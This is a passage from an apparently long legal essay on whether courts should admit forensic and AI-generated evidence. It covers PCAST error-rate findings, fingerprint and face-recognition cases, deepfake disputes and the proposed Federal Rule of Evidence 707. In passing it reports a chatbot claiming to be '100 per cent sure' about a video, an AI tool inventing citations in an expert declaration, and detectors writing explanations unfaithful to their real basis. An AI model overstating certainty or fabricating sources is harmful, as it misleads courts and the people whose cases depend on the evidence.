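| Hair | Not established | 9 of 80 declared matches wrong |
| Bite marks | Far from valid | False positives typically above 10%, sometimes far above |

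Bite-mark examiners did badly even though some of the studies were easy. Several studies always included the true biter among the candidates, so an examiner could get some answers right by elimination. Skin also stretches and distorts marks so much that, in a 2010 experiment with known biters, current procedures could not reliably include or exclude anyone. Examiners did not even agree consistently on which injuries were human bites. Some practitioners worried that excluding the evidence would make convictions harder to get. PCAST replied that the remedy for an invalid method is to develop a valid one, and that developing one for bite marks was unlikely to be worth much money.

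Study design also mattered in firearms examination. Examiners had long described their accuracy as near perfect, but PCAST found signs that many older studies had understated the false-positive rate at least a hundredfold. A vendor's test of its own detector deserves similar suspicion until someone has checked how the vendor chose the files.

The fingerprint research is now the best model of such testing. The FBI and the nonprofit Noblis published their first black-box study in 2011, five years after an FBI committee recommended one. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* gives its false-positive rate as 0.1 percent. (PCAST's figure of 1 in 604 comes from the same study but leaves out inconclusive answers.) The institute explains the 0.1 percent as one wrong answer per 1,000 declared matches, which mistakes the false-positive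 rate for the share of declared matches that are wrong. Jurors could easily make the same mistake as this Justice Department agency.

A newer study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), used pairs from searches of the FBI's current database, the situation that misled the examiners in Mayfield's case. Each examiner received 100 pairs, 80 of them non-matching, and did not know the proportions (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*). In 14,224 answers, the 156 examiners correctly declared a match on 62.6 percent of the matching pairs and wrongly declared one on 0.2 percent of the non-matching pairs.

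Those figures give a declared match a likelihood ratio of about 300, compared with 18 for the invented detector and 7 for the same detector on reposted files. If nothing but a database search points to a person and the starting odds that the person left the print are 1 to 1,000, a declared match raises them only to about 1 to 3. One participant made most of the false matches, so an average can hide a bad examiner. No two examiners made the same false match, which suggests that a second examiner who doesn't know the first answer would catch many of these errors. No second FBI examiner checked the Mayfield match without knowing the first answer.

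### How prosecutors and courts replied

The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents 2,500 district attorneys, wrote to President Obama to dispute the logic of PCAST's 2016 report. Ely, writing for the association of state attorneys general, correctly noted that the report bound no prosecutor or court. PCAST had expressly left admissibility to judges, but urged them never to allow claims such as "100 percent certainty" or a "zero" error rate. PCAST (2017) answered its critics in an addendum. Its main point, which a defence lawyer later quoted to a New Jersey judge, was that the only way to establish a subjective method's reliability is to test how often examiners get it right.

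That judge was hearing the case of French Lee, whom police accused of burgling a pizza restaurant twice in September 2018, taking $168. Only fingerprints linked Lee to the burglaries. His lawyer asked the court to exclude the fingerprint testimony, relying on the 2009 and 2016 reports. The judge admitted it without a hearing, because New Jersey courts had accepted fingerprints for over 100 years, several federal courts had found the method reliable, and the defence had cited no decision that called it unreliable. The jury convicted him.

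In *State v. French G. Lee* (2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court held unanimously that this was not enough. The prosecution has to prove reliability, and the judge should have examined it before the jury heard the expert. Ankney reports in *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator* that, according to the court, all four federal appeals rulings the prosecution cited predated the 2016 report, and two predated the 2009 one. After a century of acceptance, no published New Jersey decision had examined the method in depth, and each court had relied on the ones before it.

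Prosecutors had told the court in the *State's Combined Response to Amicus Briefs* (State of New Jersey, 2026) that a costly hearing would only "re-establish what is already known". They may be right about the result, since PCAST itself found fingerprint analysis valid. But the court can also use the hearing to decide what limits to place on the testimony and what to tell jurors about errors, which the old precedents did not settle. The New Jersey Supreme Court (2026) recalled a retired judge, Carmen Messano, to conduct the hearing, with an appointment from September 2026 to March 2027 or until further order. Lee's conviction stands in the meantime, but it will be overturned if the court finds the evidence unreliable.

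Early DNA evidence had a reputation for infallibility, although laboratories had no consistent rules for declaring a match. In *People v. Castro*, a 1989 New York murder case, the judge held a 15-week hearing, and independent experts for both sides came to agree that the DNA evidence in the case was unreliable. The judge excluded it. Scientists then developed better methods, and DNA became the standard for judging other forensic techniques. Many biologists outside crime laboratories used and understood DNA analysis, an advantage that most forensic methods lacked. Deepfake detection has a similar advantage because academic researchers already publish tests of it that vendors do not control.

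### Gunshot detection and face recognition

ShotSpotter, sold by SoundThinking, uses microphones around a city to detect loud, sudden noises, and alerts the police when one seems to be gunfire. Traffic and construction can also set it off. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law journal article, calls the technology untested and unvetted.

Courts have mostly admitted gunshot-detection evidence. In Florida, police responding to an alert found a teenager with a gun, and an expert testified that the system could place gunfire within 25 metres with 97 percent accuracy, according to The Firearm Firm, a law firm. The Florida District Court of Appeal (2023) found no error in admitting the expert's testimony. The 97 percent figure appears to measure how accurately the system locates actual gunfire, not how often a firework or a backfiring truck triggers an alert, which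 is the false-positive rate. The missing rate mattered less in that case because the police found the gun, but it would matter a great deal if the alert were the main evidence that anyone had fired.

In *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, Clark and Dooher, SoundThinking's chief executive and a colleague, present a June 2025 ruling by a federal appeals court as a vindication. The court rejected a plaintiff's argument that ShotSpotter evidence was prejudicial and untrustworthy. Like the old fingerprint rulings, this one allowed a jury to hear the evidence but did not measure its accuracy. Rulings about police conduct do not measure accuracy either. Hall (2026) reports in *Pa. Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system* that Pennsylvania's highest court upheld an arrest that began with an alert. Police, however, can act on much weaker information than a conviction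 requires.

Testing can also come too late to help a defendant. The Boston Bar Association's *When Technology Testifies* describes a Massachusetts man named Rios, who produced an electrical engineer's report only after a jury had convicted him. The engineer complained that ShotSpotter's forensic report had too little detail for anyone to assess its accuracy. The trial judge refused a new trial.

Face recognition software compares a photo with a database and returns a ranked list of similar faces. In a Jersey City murder investigation, police searched with a man's Instagram picture, and the officer's report recorded "a positive match" for Tybear Miles, but the lists were less clear. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), one search ranked Miles eighth of ten possible matches, while in another his pictures took the first five places. Neither list establishes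 that the man in the picture was Miles, let alone that he fired the gun. The court ordered the prosecution to disclose which tools the police had used and how, but postponed deciding on the software's source code. It could not assess the software's reliability because nobody had developed a record on it. Three years earlier, a New Jersey appeals panel quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, said that no court in the state had tested the technology or found it reliable.

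Police often use the software only to find a suspect and then look for other evidence, so prosecutors in Miles's case argued that its accuracy was irrelevant to the trial. But the search can influence the rest of the investigation, as it did for Mayfield, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counts at least eight wrongful arrests nationally after misidentifications. In Cleveland, police used a Clearview AI search to get a warrant for a man's home. NACDL's *State v. Tolbert* describes defence groups' argument that the warrant application concealed where the identification came from. A judge excluded the gun and other evidence found under the warrant, and The Record reports that the prosecutors appealed, saying they probably could not win without it. If the application had mentioned the Clearview search, the judge who issued the warrant could have asked how reliable it was.

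### How far the comparison holds

In both the human and software cases, the wording was stronger than the measurements justified. A hair that could have come from many people was described as a match to one, and a candidate on a list was called "a positive match". Grok's claim to be "100 per cent sure" about the video of Netanyahu in the café is a similar overstatement, and a model can produce such phrases much faster than an examiner can.

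Software has the advantage of being easy to test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing evaluation of fingerprint-matching programs, to which companies submit new versions. ROC (2026), one of the vendors, reports that it came first of 22 entries on a set of 5,259 crime-scene prints. Biometric Update's *ELFT shows improvements in latent fingerprint biometrics accuracy* reports that, on one FBI collection, the best program missed the true source in about 2 percent of searches when set to allow false candidates in 1 percent. Deepfake detectors could go through the same process. The explaining detector that took 3.8 seconds per answer would get through 2,000 files of known origin in a little over two hours, so a proponent can hardly argue that testing would take years.

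A test of this kind checks only the verdicts. The errors in the FBI's hair testimony were mainly in its wording, and reviewers found them by reading transcripts. Finding errors in AI-written explanations would take the same slow, expensive reading.

Accuracy measurements also stay valid longer for fingerprint examiners than for AI detectors. Finger ridges do not change in response to examiners' methods, and wearing gloves prevents a print rather than leaving a misleading one. A forger can run a fake through a detector before releasing it and keep changing it until it passes. New generators make a detector less accurate even when nobody is trying to evade it, as the tests on unfamiliar videos showed. Detectors are also updated, and one version's error rate does not carry over to the next. A court could accept a black-box study of fingerprint examiners from several years ago, but for a detector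 it should ask for tests on recent fakes using the version that produced the exhibit.

Copies of a program also make the same mistakes. The fingerprint examiners in the 2025 study did not repeat each other's false matches, so a second opinion was useful. A second laboratory running the same detector on the same file will probably get the same wrong answer, and the flaw will affect every case that used that version. Discovering the flaw could expose all of those cases at once, if someone can still retest the files. The FBI could recheck old hair comparisons because the hairs had survived. Anyone who offers a detector's result as evidence should have to preserve the original file and the software version, because the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone has reason to doubt it.

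## Deciding admissibility under existing evidence rules

Trial judges cannot wait to rule until a detector has been tested as thoroughly as the FBI eventually tested fingerprint examiners. When a party objects to an AI-written explanation, the judge has to determine who is offering it and what it is supposed to prove, then whether the method behind it is reliable and was reliably applied to the file. The judge also needs to know what other evidence exists about the file, because that often settles the dispute.

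### Who offers the text, and what for

No federal rule requires all evidence to be reliable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts memos for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, points out that the rules single out hearsay and expert testimony for reliability checks. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as true. The definition covers only statements by people, so a chatbot's paragraph is not hearsay. The expert rules clearly apply only when an expert testifies, so a judge should begin by asking which witness, if any, will answer questions about the text.

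The accuracy of an AI-written explanation can be almost irrelevant, depending on why it is offered as evidence. Suppose a news website takes down a video after a chatbot calls it fake, and the person who filmed it sues. The website can offer the chatbot's answer to explain why its editors acted, and the jury can use it for that purpose without believing it. If the website offers the same answer to prove that the video is fake, the answer is useful only if the chatbot can tell whether a video is fake.

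The AI-written explanation also has less effect on whether the video is admitted than lawyers may hope. A witness who says "I filmed this" normally gives a reasonable jury enough evidence to find the video genuine, and an explanation that contradicts the witness does not change that. The jury sees the video, and the parties then argue over whether it should also see the explanation.

### What an expert has to show

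Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, that it is based on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. An amendment in December 2023 clarified that the judge must find it more likely than not that each requirement is met. Many judges had been leaving the quality of an expert's data, or the way the expert applied a method, for the jury to decide. The amendment also put more emphasis on the expert's conclusions, so a judge may exclude testimony that overstates a detector's result even if the examiner ran the detector exactly as the manual directs.

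To assess a method's reliability, federal judges usually start with the questions the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The list is flexible, and no single answer is decisive. When software gives a verdict and also writes reasons for it, judges need to ask each question twice, once about the verdict and once about the reasons.

| Daubert question | Applied to the verdict | Applied to the written reasons |
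|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Look for tests of the same version on files of known origin that resemble the exhibit | Check each statement against the file, then hide the region it cites and rerun the detector |
| What is the error rate? | False positives and false negatives at the cut-off used | Share of statements that do not match the file |
| Have other specialists reviewed it? | Often for academic detectors, less often for commercial ones | Rarely, and a review of how plausible the text sounds is not enough |
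| Do standards govern its use? | No agreed cut-off or limit on how degraded a file may be | No agreed prompt, number of runs or way of counting errors |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | Perhaps as one piece of evidence among several | No sign of this so far |

A detector can give accurate verdicts but poor explanations, and Rule 702 does not require a judge to admit or exclude the two together. The judge can let an examiner report the verdict with its error rates and keep the detector's written explanation, such as a paragraph about a shadow, from the jury.

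Judges also ask whether the method fits the question in the case. Capra cites *Washington v. Puloka*, in which a Washington court excluded AI output because the software's makers had not designed it for that purpose. Opposing lawyers could raise the same objection to a general chatbot, and most clearly to ChatGPT, because OpenAI has disclaimed any ability to detect AI-generated content.

Some states, including New York, still use the older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires specialists in the relevant field to generally accept a method. Much therefore depends on which field the court considers relevant. Developers of language models may well agree that their systems describe pictures competently, but a court needs to know whether forensic examiners accept such descriptions as evidence of fabrication. Daniel, a forensic examiner, reports that the US standards agency NIST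 and several independent evaluations found no single detection approach reliable enough to use alone across types of media. If specialists do not accept a detector's verdict by itself, the reasons attached to that verdict are very unlikely to meet this test.

Legal scholars disagree about how much an expert must explain about how the software works. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, in an article excerpted in the committee's agenda book, want the expert to trace the path from the system's design to the conclusion in the case. They doubt that a neural network can ever allow this, because nobody can say how its hidden layers connect an input with a result. They worry about software that gets the right answer for a bad reason, such as a program that told huskies from wolves by looking for snow in the background. Feigenson and Carney would accept good test results instead, but testing exposes the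 snow problem only if someone thought to include wolves without snow.

Rewald and Simon's "explainable-enough" standard, which requires a reproducible audit trail, falls between these positions. The amount of explanation required could vary with the type of evidence and increase as AI becomes more transparent. The standard would have caught the worst practices in the cases below, where experts could not reconstruct what they had done. But a reproducible method isn't necessarily accurate, since a program that looks for snow will make the same mistake every time. A judge could use the audit trail to decide whether the evidence deserves a hearing, and the error rates to decide whether it should reach the jury.

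Who should test the software is also in dispute. In a February 2026 letter to the committee, the US Justice Department argued that a general validation by a university is meaningless for forensic work because it does not test the software with a particular laboratory's instruments, staff and intended use. The department is right that a laboratory must check its own work, but a judge also needs outside tests on files of known origin. Those tests show whether the software works, while a laboratory's own checks mainly show that its staff can run it.

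### Experts who relied on AI

Courts have had more practice with experts who used AI to check or draft their work than with experts who used it to judge a video. The most instructive example is *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), a trust dispute in Saratoga County, New York. A nephew accused his aunt, who managed his trust, of keeping a house in the Bahamas for too long. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have earned if it had sold the house and put the money in an index fund, and he cross-checked his figures with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. When he testified, he could not recall his prompt, say what sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. The judge asked Copilot the same question about the fund on three court computers and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.

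Copilot's answers differ by about 0.3 percent, which would matter little in a damages estimate, but Schopf thought any variation at all cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence. An examiner who uses AI to assess a video and keeps neither the prompt nor the earlier runs has lost the best evidence of how stable the AI's conclusion was.

Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. The reply recommended having experts verify them, which he took as a sign that Copilot's developers saw the need for human supervision. That part of the ruling is weak, because a reply that the figures were fully reliable would not have justified admitting them.

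Ranson said that people in his field generally accept AI tools for drafting expert reports, but he could not name a publication that said so. Schopf contrasted this with *People v. Wakefield*, in which New York's highest court accepted AI-assisted DNA software after a full hearing on its formulas and the peer-reviewed studies behind it. Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that it should go through a Frye hearing. He is a county judge, so other courts need not follow his ruling. The AI discussion also did not decide the case, because Schopf had already rejected Ranson's figures for other reasons, including a start date more than three years before the trust owned the house.

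A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, argues that the court did not need a special AI rule. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand over the spreadsheet, and one who asks a chatbot has to hand over the queries for the same reason. This reasoning seems right as long as there is an expert to ask.

A court can exclude an expert's testimony even if the expert understands the software behind it. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert who had used two commercial tools to value eight patents. He could not explain how one of them, Derwent, calculated its score for a patent's importance. He understood the other, IPLytics, but gave no reason for weighting its inputs equally, and the judge doubted that a factor such as the number of inventors indicates what a patent is worth. A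 video examiner would make the same mistake by explaining how a detector maps a face and then assuming that whatever the map highlights is a sign of fabrication.

Courts have been more willing to admit testimony from experts who gave AI only a minor role in their work. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, an expert with decades of engineering experience concluded that a maul for splitting logs had a defective design. He finished his report and then asked ChatGPT to confirm it. The court saw little risk that this had affected his method and let him testify. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, by contrast, the court excluded an expert's declaration after learning that an AI tool had drafted parts of it and invented citations that the expert had not checked.

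One way to tell such cases apart is to remove everything the AI contributed and see whether an opinion remains. An opinion can remain if a video examiner wrote down what the file showed before running the detector, but not if the detector's paragraph is the examiner's only finding.

### When no expert testifies

A party that offers a device's output without an expert may need very little evidence that the device works. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman testified that she had put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to her own home and followed it to the defendant's address. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had tested one once before by mailing it to her brother. The federal appeals court found this testimony sufficient. The ruling did little harm in that case because anyone can check an AirTag's location by going to the address,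 but no one can check a deepfake detector's result that way.

The court relied on Rule 901(b)(9), which lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system by showing that it "produces an accurate result". The rule governs authentication, despite wording that sounds like a reliability test, so the proponent needs to offer only enough evidence to satisfy a reasonable jury. According to an official note to a related rule, authenticating a computer's output establishes only that the output came from the computer.

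Judges use Rule 901(b)(9) rarely and inconsistently. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, found 19 federal opinions that discussed the rule between January 2020 and April 2026. The proponent had relied on it in only two of them. Some judges demanded proof of accuracy. One in Mississippi rejected certificates for data on a UPS truck's movements because they did not address the system's accuracy. In *United States v. Gogic*, a New York court refused spreadsheets of encrypted messages because the certificate did not show where the information came from or whether it was reliable. Capra suggests that the *Gogic* court may have erred by treating reliability as part of authentication, so a judge who uses the rule this way runs some risk of reversal on appeal.

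Rule 403 looks better suited to a persuasive AI-written explanation of doubtful accuracy, but appeals courts have limited how judges can apply it. The rule allows a judge to exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its probative value, meaning how far it helps to prove something that matters. Appeals courts generally measure probative value by assuming that the jury will believe the evidence. In 2013, the Ninth Circuit held that a trial judge had made a legal error by excluding a birth certificate as untrustworthy. On that approach, an explanation that concludes a video is fake has enormous probative value in a case that depends on the video, and a judge cannot discount that value because of doubts about the software.

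The Justice Department also points to Rule 611(a), which gives judges control over how parties present evidence. Capra collected 25 kinds of orders courts had issued under that rule, and none excluded evidence for being unreliable.

In its letter, the department denies that there is a gap and calls the problem largely hypothetical, supported by only a handful of anecdotal cases. Parties already have to authenticate machine output, experts already have to show that their tools are reliable, and judges already hear objections that an ordinary witness is straying into specialised knowledge. The department also argues that if a piece of output needs an expert, Rule 702 already applies, and if it does not, a new reliability test would only burden evidence that courts admit every day. Its best example is Cellebrite, software that copies the contents of phones. Every federal appeals court to consider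 the question has allowed ordinary witnesses to introduce what Cellebrite extracts.

But Cellebrite copies messages that were already on the phone, while an AI-written explanation contains a conclusion that had not been recorded anywhere. The department acknowledges in a footnote that it typically presents testimony under Rule 702 when the witness interprets extracted data, for example by saying that a gap in a log indicates a deletion.

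Nicole Owens, who heads the federal defenders' office in Idaho, told the committee that the shortage of reported cases proves little, because trial judges often settle these questions without a written opinion. She described officers and case agents introducing results from software they had neither designed nor tested.

Still, if the department is right that Rule 702 covers any output that would need an expert, a judge can exclude a chatbot's conclusion because no qualified person has offered it. Rule 701 supports this by barring ordinary witnesses from giving opinions based on specialised knowledge. But a witness may claim to be repeating ChatGPT's conclusion rather than giving an opinion. Bellin describes this gap in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog.

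### How courts settle authenticity disputes now

In the recent disputes that Capra collected, judges relied mainly on witnesses, records of who had held the file, and their own inspection of the evidence. The clearest fabrication was in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a 2025 housing case in California. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that a witness in a video spoke in a monotone, that her mouth did not match her words, and that she differed from how she appeared in an authentic video. The metadata attributed one of the plaintiffs' videos to an iPhone 6, although their account required features found only on an iPhone 15 or later. Kolakowski dismissed the case as a sanction.

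Kolakowski's reasons resemble the ones a detector writes, but she had an authentic recording for comparison and a metadata conflict that anyone could verify. The exhibit was also, in Capra's view, one of the worst deepfakes ever made. Kolakowski remained suspicious of the plaintiffs' other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and technical expertise to examine them.

*DeMissie v. Ford* (2026) reached the opposite result. A man suing over a confrontation with casino security claimed that someone had inserted speech he never uttered into the recordings, and he pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance footage. The police department's systems administrator said the department could not add audio or video to an original recording, and the casino's forensic analyst concluded that the casino's files were authentic. The judge watched the footage, found no sign of alteration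 and rejected the claim. Like a shadow or a blur, the jolt may well have been there, but the plaintiff had nothing to connect it with fabrication. Because he sought sanctions over altered evidence, he had to prove his claim more likely than not, a heavier burden than authenticating a video requires.

In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal judge in Virginia accepted a disputed audio recording after hearing from someone who knew the speaker's voice. Capra objects that deepfakes can fool such witnesses. Their recognition of a voice was good evidence when voices were hard to imitate, but a judge who hears a specific challenge to a recording now has reason to ask for more.

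A lawyer can also tell the jury that a video is fake without offering evidence, as the defence did in *State v. Amyda*. On appeal, the Iowa Court of Appeals treated fabrication as a question of weight. Capra regards that as an opening for the liar's dividend. A judge who admits the video can still require some factual basis before a lawyer makes the accusation to the jury, and should not accept a chatbot's explanation as that basis.

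New York's court was the most divided. FBI agents searching the computer of a man known as B.W. found three videos that appeared to show a woman's live-in boyfriend sexually abusing her 14-year-old daughter. B.W. said he had hacked into the family's security camera. Neither he nor anyone shown in the videos testified, and the videos were the county's only evidence of abuse. The lower courts accepted them and found that the mother had failed to protect her children. Chief Judge Wilson (2026) wrote for the four judges who reversed in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*.

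Wilson relied on *People v. Patterson*, a 1999 decision about a video of a grocery store robbery. Under *Patterson*, someone who saw the events or ran the equipment can authenticate a video, as can any qualified witness who establishes that it truly shows what was in front of the camera. Police confirmation that the video matched the store's layout was not enough in that case, and Wilson thought the foundation in *M.S.* was weaker. B.W. had cut clips from a longer feed, he faced prosecution when he talked to the FBI, and about two and a half years passed between the theft of the videos and their discovery.

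The FBI agent's testimony did not fill the gap. The county's lawyer asked whether he had seen anything that made him believe someone had altered the footage, and he answered "No". Nobody asked whether he had looked for alterations, what tools he had used or what training he had in detecting them. A detector's report of "no sign of AI" has the same defect if nobody knows how many fakes the software misses.

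The dissenters made strong arguments. Judge Troutman noted that nobody had mentioned deepfakes in the family court, that the mother had identified her boyfriend and daughter in screenshots, and that the living-room cameras were positioned to record what the videos showed. She also asked whether there were enough qualified experts to testify in every such case. Judge Singas argued that convincing fabrications of this kind were impossible in 2019, when the videos were made, and in 2022, when police recovered them. Police had also found objects from the videos in a locked bedroom that had no camera. In one video the boyfriend asked the girl about a "shot", and the county proved that she had received two vaccinations shortly before the video's date stamp. Wilson replied that the likelihood of alteration was irrelevant because the county had the burden of establishing reliability and had not met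 it.

Wilson is right that if a forger starts from real footage, the furniture will already be correct. The locked bedroom is much better evidence, because a man who had hacked only a living-room camera had no obvious way of seeing inside it. Other judges can use this distinction without adopting either side's view of the case. A matching detail proves little if a forger could have copied it from available footage, but a good deal if the forger probably could not have known it. An AI-written explanation that describes only the pixels will rarely contain details that a forger probably could not have known.

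### Examining the phone instead of the file

Police in *M.S.* had also seized the boyfriend's computers and cameras, but the county offered no evidence from them at trial. Daniel would have started with those devices. He says that in more than sixteen years of forensic work, only examining the source device has consistently given him a reliable basis for calling a disputed image genuine.

A phone keeps records that a forger would have to falsify together. The operating system logs when a file appeared and which app created it, file names follow a sequence, and location data and network logs may place the phone at the scene. If someone produces a screenshot of a threatening message but the phone's message database, notifications and backups contain no such message, the screenshot is probably fabricated. The Kennedys article makes a similar case for inspecting metadata and raw file structure,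 which stay fairly consistent over time, while a detector's result can change with each update. It also criticises detection scores presented without other possible explanations for the result, such as compression.

Daniel's confidence rests on his experience, which PCAST would not accept in place of a measured error rate. Still, the other side's expert can check most of his findings one by one, which nobody can do with a score of 0.94. The method also requires the phone, which the owner may have lost or may refuse to hand over, and if footage has passed through several accounts, the source device may be unknown. Rewald and Simon warn that demanding too much corroboration can waste useful evidence, which is a real danger for war footage. When someone does have the device, though, a judge should hesitate before spending a day on a detector's explanation of a compressed copy.

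### One hearing, ruled on twice

In an invented case, a warehouse worker sues his employer, saying a supervisor shoved him. He offers a phone video that a coworker filmed at night and sent through a messaging app. The company calls it a deepfake and offers the output of the detector from the earlier disclosure sheet: a verdict of "fake", a score of 0.94, and a paragraph about an unnatural shadow under the supervisor's chin. The coworker testifies that she filmed the video, which is enough to admit it under the federal standard. If nobody had claimed to have filmed it, a New York judge might exclude it after *M.S.* without considering the detector's explanation.

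The company first calls a forensic examiner, who has kept records of every run. The judge accepts that jurors need help with deepfakes but questions the test data because it contained no night footage. The examiner asks for a week and tests 200 genuine and 200 fake night videos, each reposted five times. The detector flags 60 of the fakes and 24 of the genuine videos, rates of 30 and 12 percent, so its likelihood ratio is 2.5 instead of the 7 on the original sheet. She also reports that hiding the chin lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.93.

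The judge rules that the witness may tell the jury about the detector's verdict if she also gives the 30 and 12 percent figures. She may not mention the score, because the developers calibrated it on a collection that was half fake. The judge also excludes the paragraph about the shadow because the detector did not depend on the shadow. Another judge might reasonably exclude the verdict as well, since a ratio of 2.5 adds little and could take half a day to explain.

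The coworker still has her phone, and the examiner finds the original video in its camera roll, between two ordinary photos from the same shift. The messaging app's records show the video was sent from the phone two minutes after it was filmed. The company must now decide whether to call the examiner to testify at all, because the worker's lawyer will ask what she found.

Suppose instead that the company has no examiner and calls its human resources manager, who uploaded the clip and printed the result. She can authenticate the printout, but she does not know the software version, the cut-off or how often the detector is wrong. She says that she tried it on two videos she knew to be genuine and it got both right, much as the woman in *Gafford* had tried the AirTag.

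The manager's test on two genuine clips shows very little. A detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine videos would pass it about 90 percent of the time, but one that wrongly flags 44 percent, as D3 did in the field test, would still pass 31 percent of the time (0.56 × 0.56). The judge excludes the verdict, the score and the paragraph as an opinion requiring specialised knowledge, which the manager cannot give under Rule 701 and nobody has supported under Rule 702. The judge adds that two clips do not show an accurate process even under Rule 901(b)(9), and does not rely on Rule 403, because distrust of the software is not a proper reason to exclude evidence under that rule. On appeal, the company could argue that the manager gave no opinion and only reported what the software wrote, and no rule squarely addresses that argument. In the meantime, the company's lawyer can ask the coworker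 for her phone.

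## Proposed rules for machine opinions and alleged deepfakes

Federal rule-makers have been trying since 2023 to close the gap that the company's lawyer would rely on in that appeal. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted two rules, neither of which is in force. Rule 707 concerns machine opinions that a party openly offers as such, and Rule 901(c) concerns photos, videos and recordings that the other side calls deepfakes. An AI-written explanation of authenticity could come under either rule, since it is a machine opinion about whether something is a deepfake.

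### Rule 707 as published

The text that the committee published in August 2025 covered machine-generated evidence that a party offered without an expert and that would have been expert testimony if it came from a person. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met the requirements of Rule 702. The text exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and scales.

This rule would have settled the case of the human resources manager. It would not matter whether she gave her own opinion or only repeated the software's, because the rule treats the output as if a person had given it. Her employer would have had to show that the detector was more likely than not reliable, and her test of it on two clips would not have been enough.

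The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received more than 70 written comments and heard 13 witnesses at two hearings. Capra counted 59 comments on Rule 707. Three supported it outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. These totals don't reliably show how many people want a reliability test, because opponents objected to the rule for different reasons. The Justice Department thought it needless and expensive. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which sides with corporate defendants, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers thought it too permissive. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, praised the rule's goals but argued that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence.

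These critics feared that if the rule set conditions for doing without an expert, lawyers would take it as permission to do so. Capra answered that lawyers can already do without one, under looser conditions than the rule would set. He compared Rule 707 to a road sign that reads "Go Back" and hopes that parties who see its requirements will call an expert instead.

The phrase "machine-generated" drew the most complaints. Lawyers warned that it could cover emails, faxes and dashcam footage. Capra thought this was a misreading, since none of those things would be expert testimony if a person supplied them. He recommended changing the phrase anyway.

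### The May 2026 redraft

Capra offered the committee three new versions, which differed mainly in when a party would need an expert.

| Version | Expert to show the judge that the AI is reliable | Expert at trial |
|---|---|---|
| One | Always | Not required |
| Two | Ordinarily; other proof in exceptional circumstances | Not required |
| Three | Always | Required, and open to cross-examination |

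The members preferred Version Two. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) prints it in full. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee. The redraft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines, following a 2020 statute, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. It writes out the four requirements of Rule 702 instead of referring to them. The party offering the evidence must give reasonable notice. The redraft also replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

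In exceptional circumstances, a party could rely on convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. A detector's verdict might one day be admitted on this basis. Its written reasons would be much harder to admit this way, because most tests measure only verdicts. The redraft does not direct judges to consider the verdict and the reasons separately.

The committee's draft note to the rule creates a further risk. Under the note, if nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show how developers trained the system and that it seldom errs. The judge should also consider whether the opponent has received enough information about "how and why the process works". A vendor whose detector writes its own reasons could offer them as that information, but they may be unfaithful, as the paragraph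 about the shadow was. The committee could prevent this by adding to the note that text generated by a system counts as an explanation of its process only if testing has shown that it is faithful.

Some smaller points are unsettled. Version Two requires the party to "provide" an expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised the committee from the beginning, takes this to allow a written affidavit, which an opponent cannot question. Roth also wants a good cause exception to the notice requirement, since a party may not know before trial that it will need such evidence. A November 2025 draft of the suggested jury instruction warned against assuming that machine output is either reliable or unreliable, while the May version warns only against assuming that it is reliable.

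### The dispute over whether to have a rule

The Justice Department told the committee in May that it would rather have no Rule 707. Its claim that existing rules are enough is weak, for the reasons Capra gives, but its practical objections are better. The rules on disclosing expert evidence require information such as the expert's qualifications and past testimony, and a machine has neither. The published rule also did not address whether a party must hand over its prompts and earlier attempts, or let the other side try its own prompts. Such disclosure and testing matter a great deal for an AI-written explanation, because the person offering it may have run the software ten times and kept the most useful answer.

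The redraft only partly meets this objection. It requires notice, and the note asks judges to consider what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the output. Capra believes that the existing duties to disclose reports and test results already apply to AI reports. Those duties probably cover the printout a party wants to use, but it is less clear that they cover other outputs the party discarded.

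The department also noted that courts often set the deadline for naming experts months before the deadline for challenging them. A party that offers AI output without an expert might therefore learn that the output's reliability is in dispute only when it is too late to name one. The party could avoid this problem by naming an expert early, but then Rule 702 would apply instead of Rule 707, an outcome Capra would consider a success.

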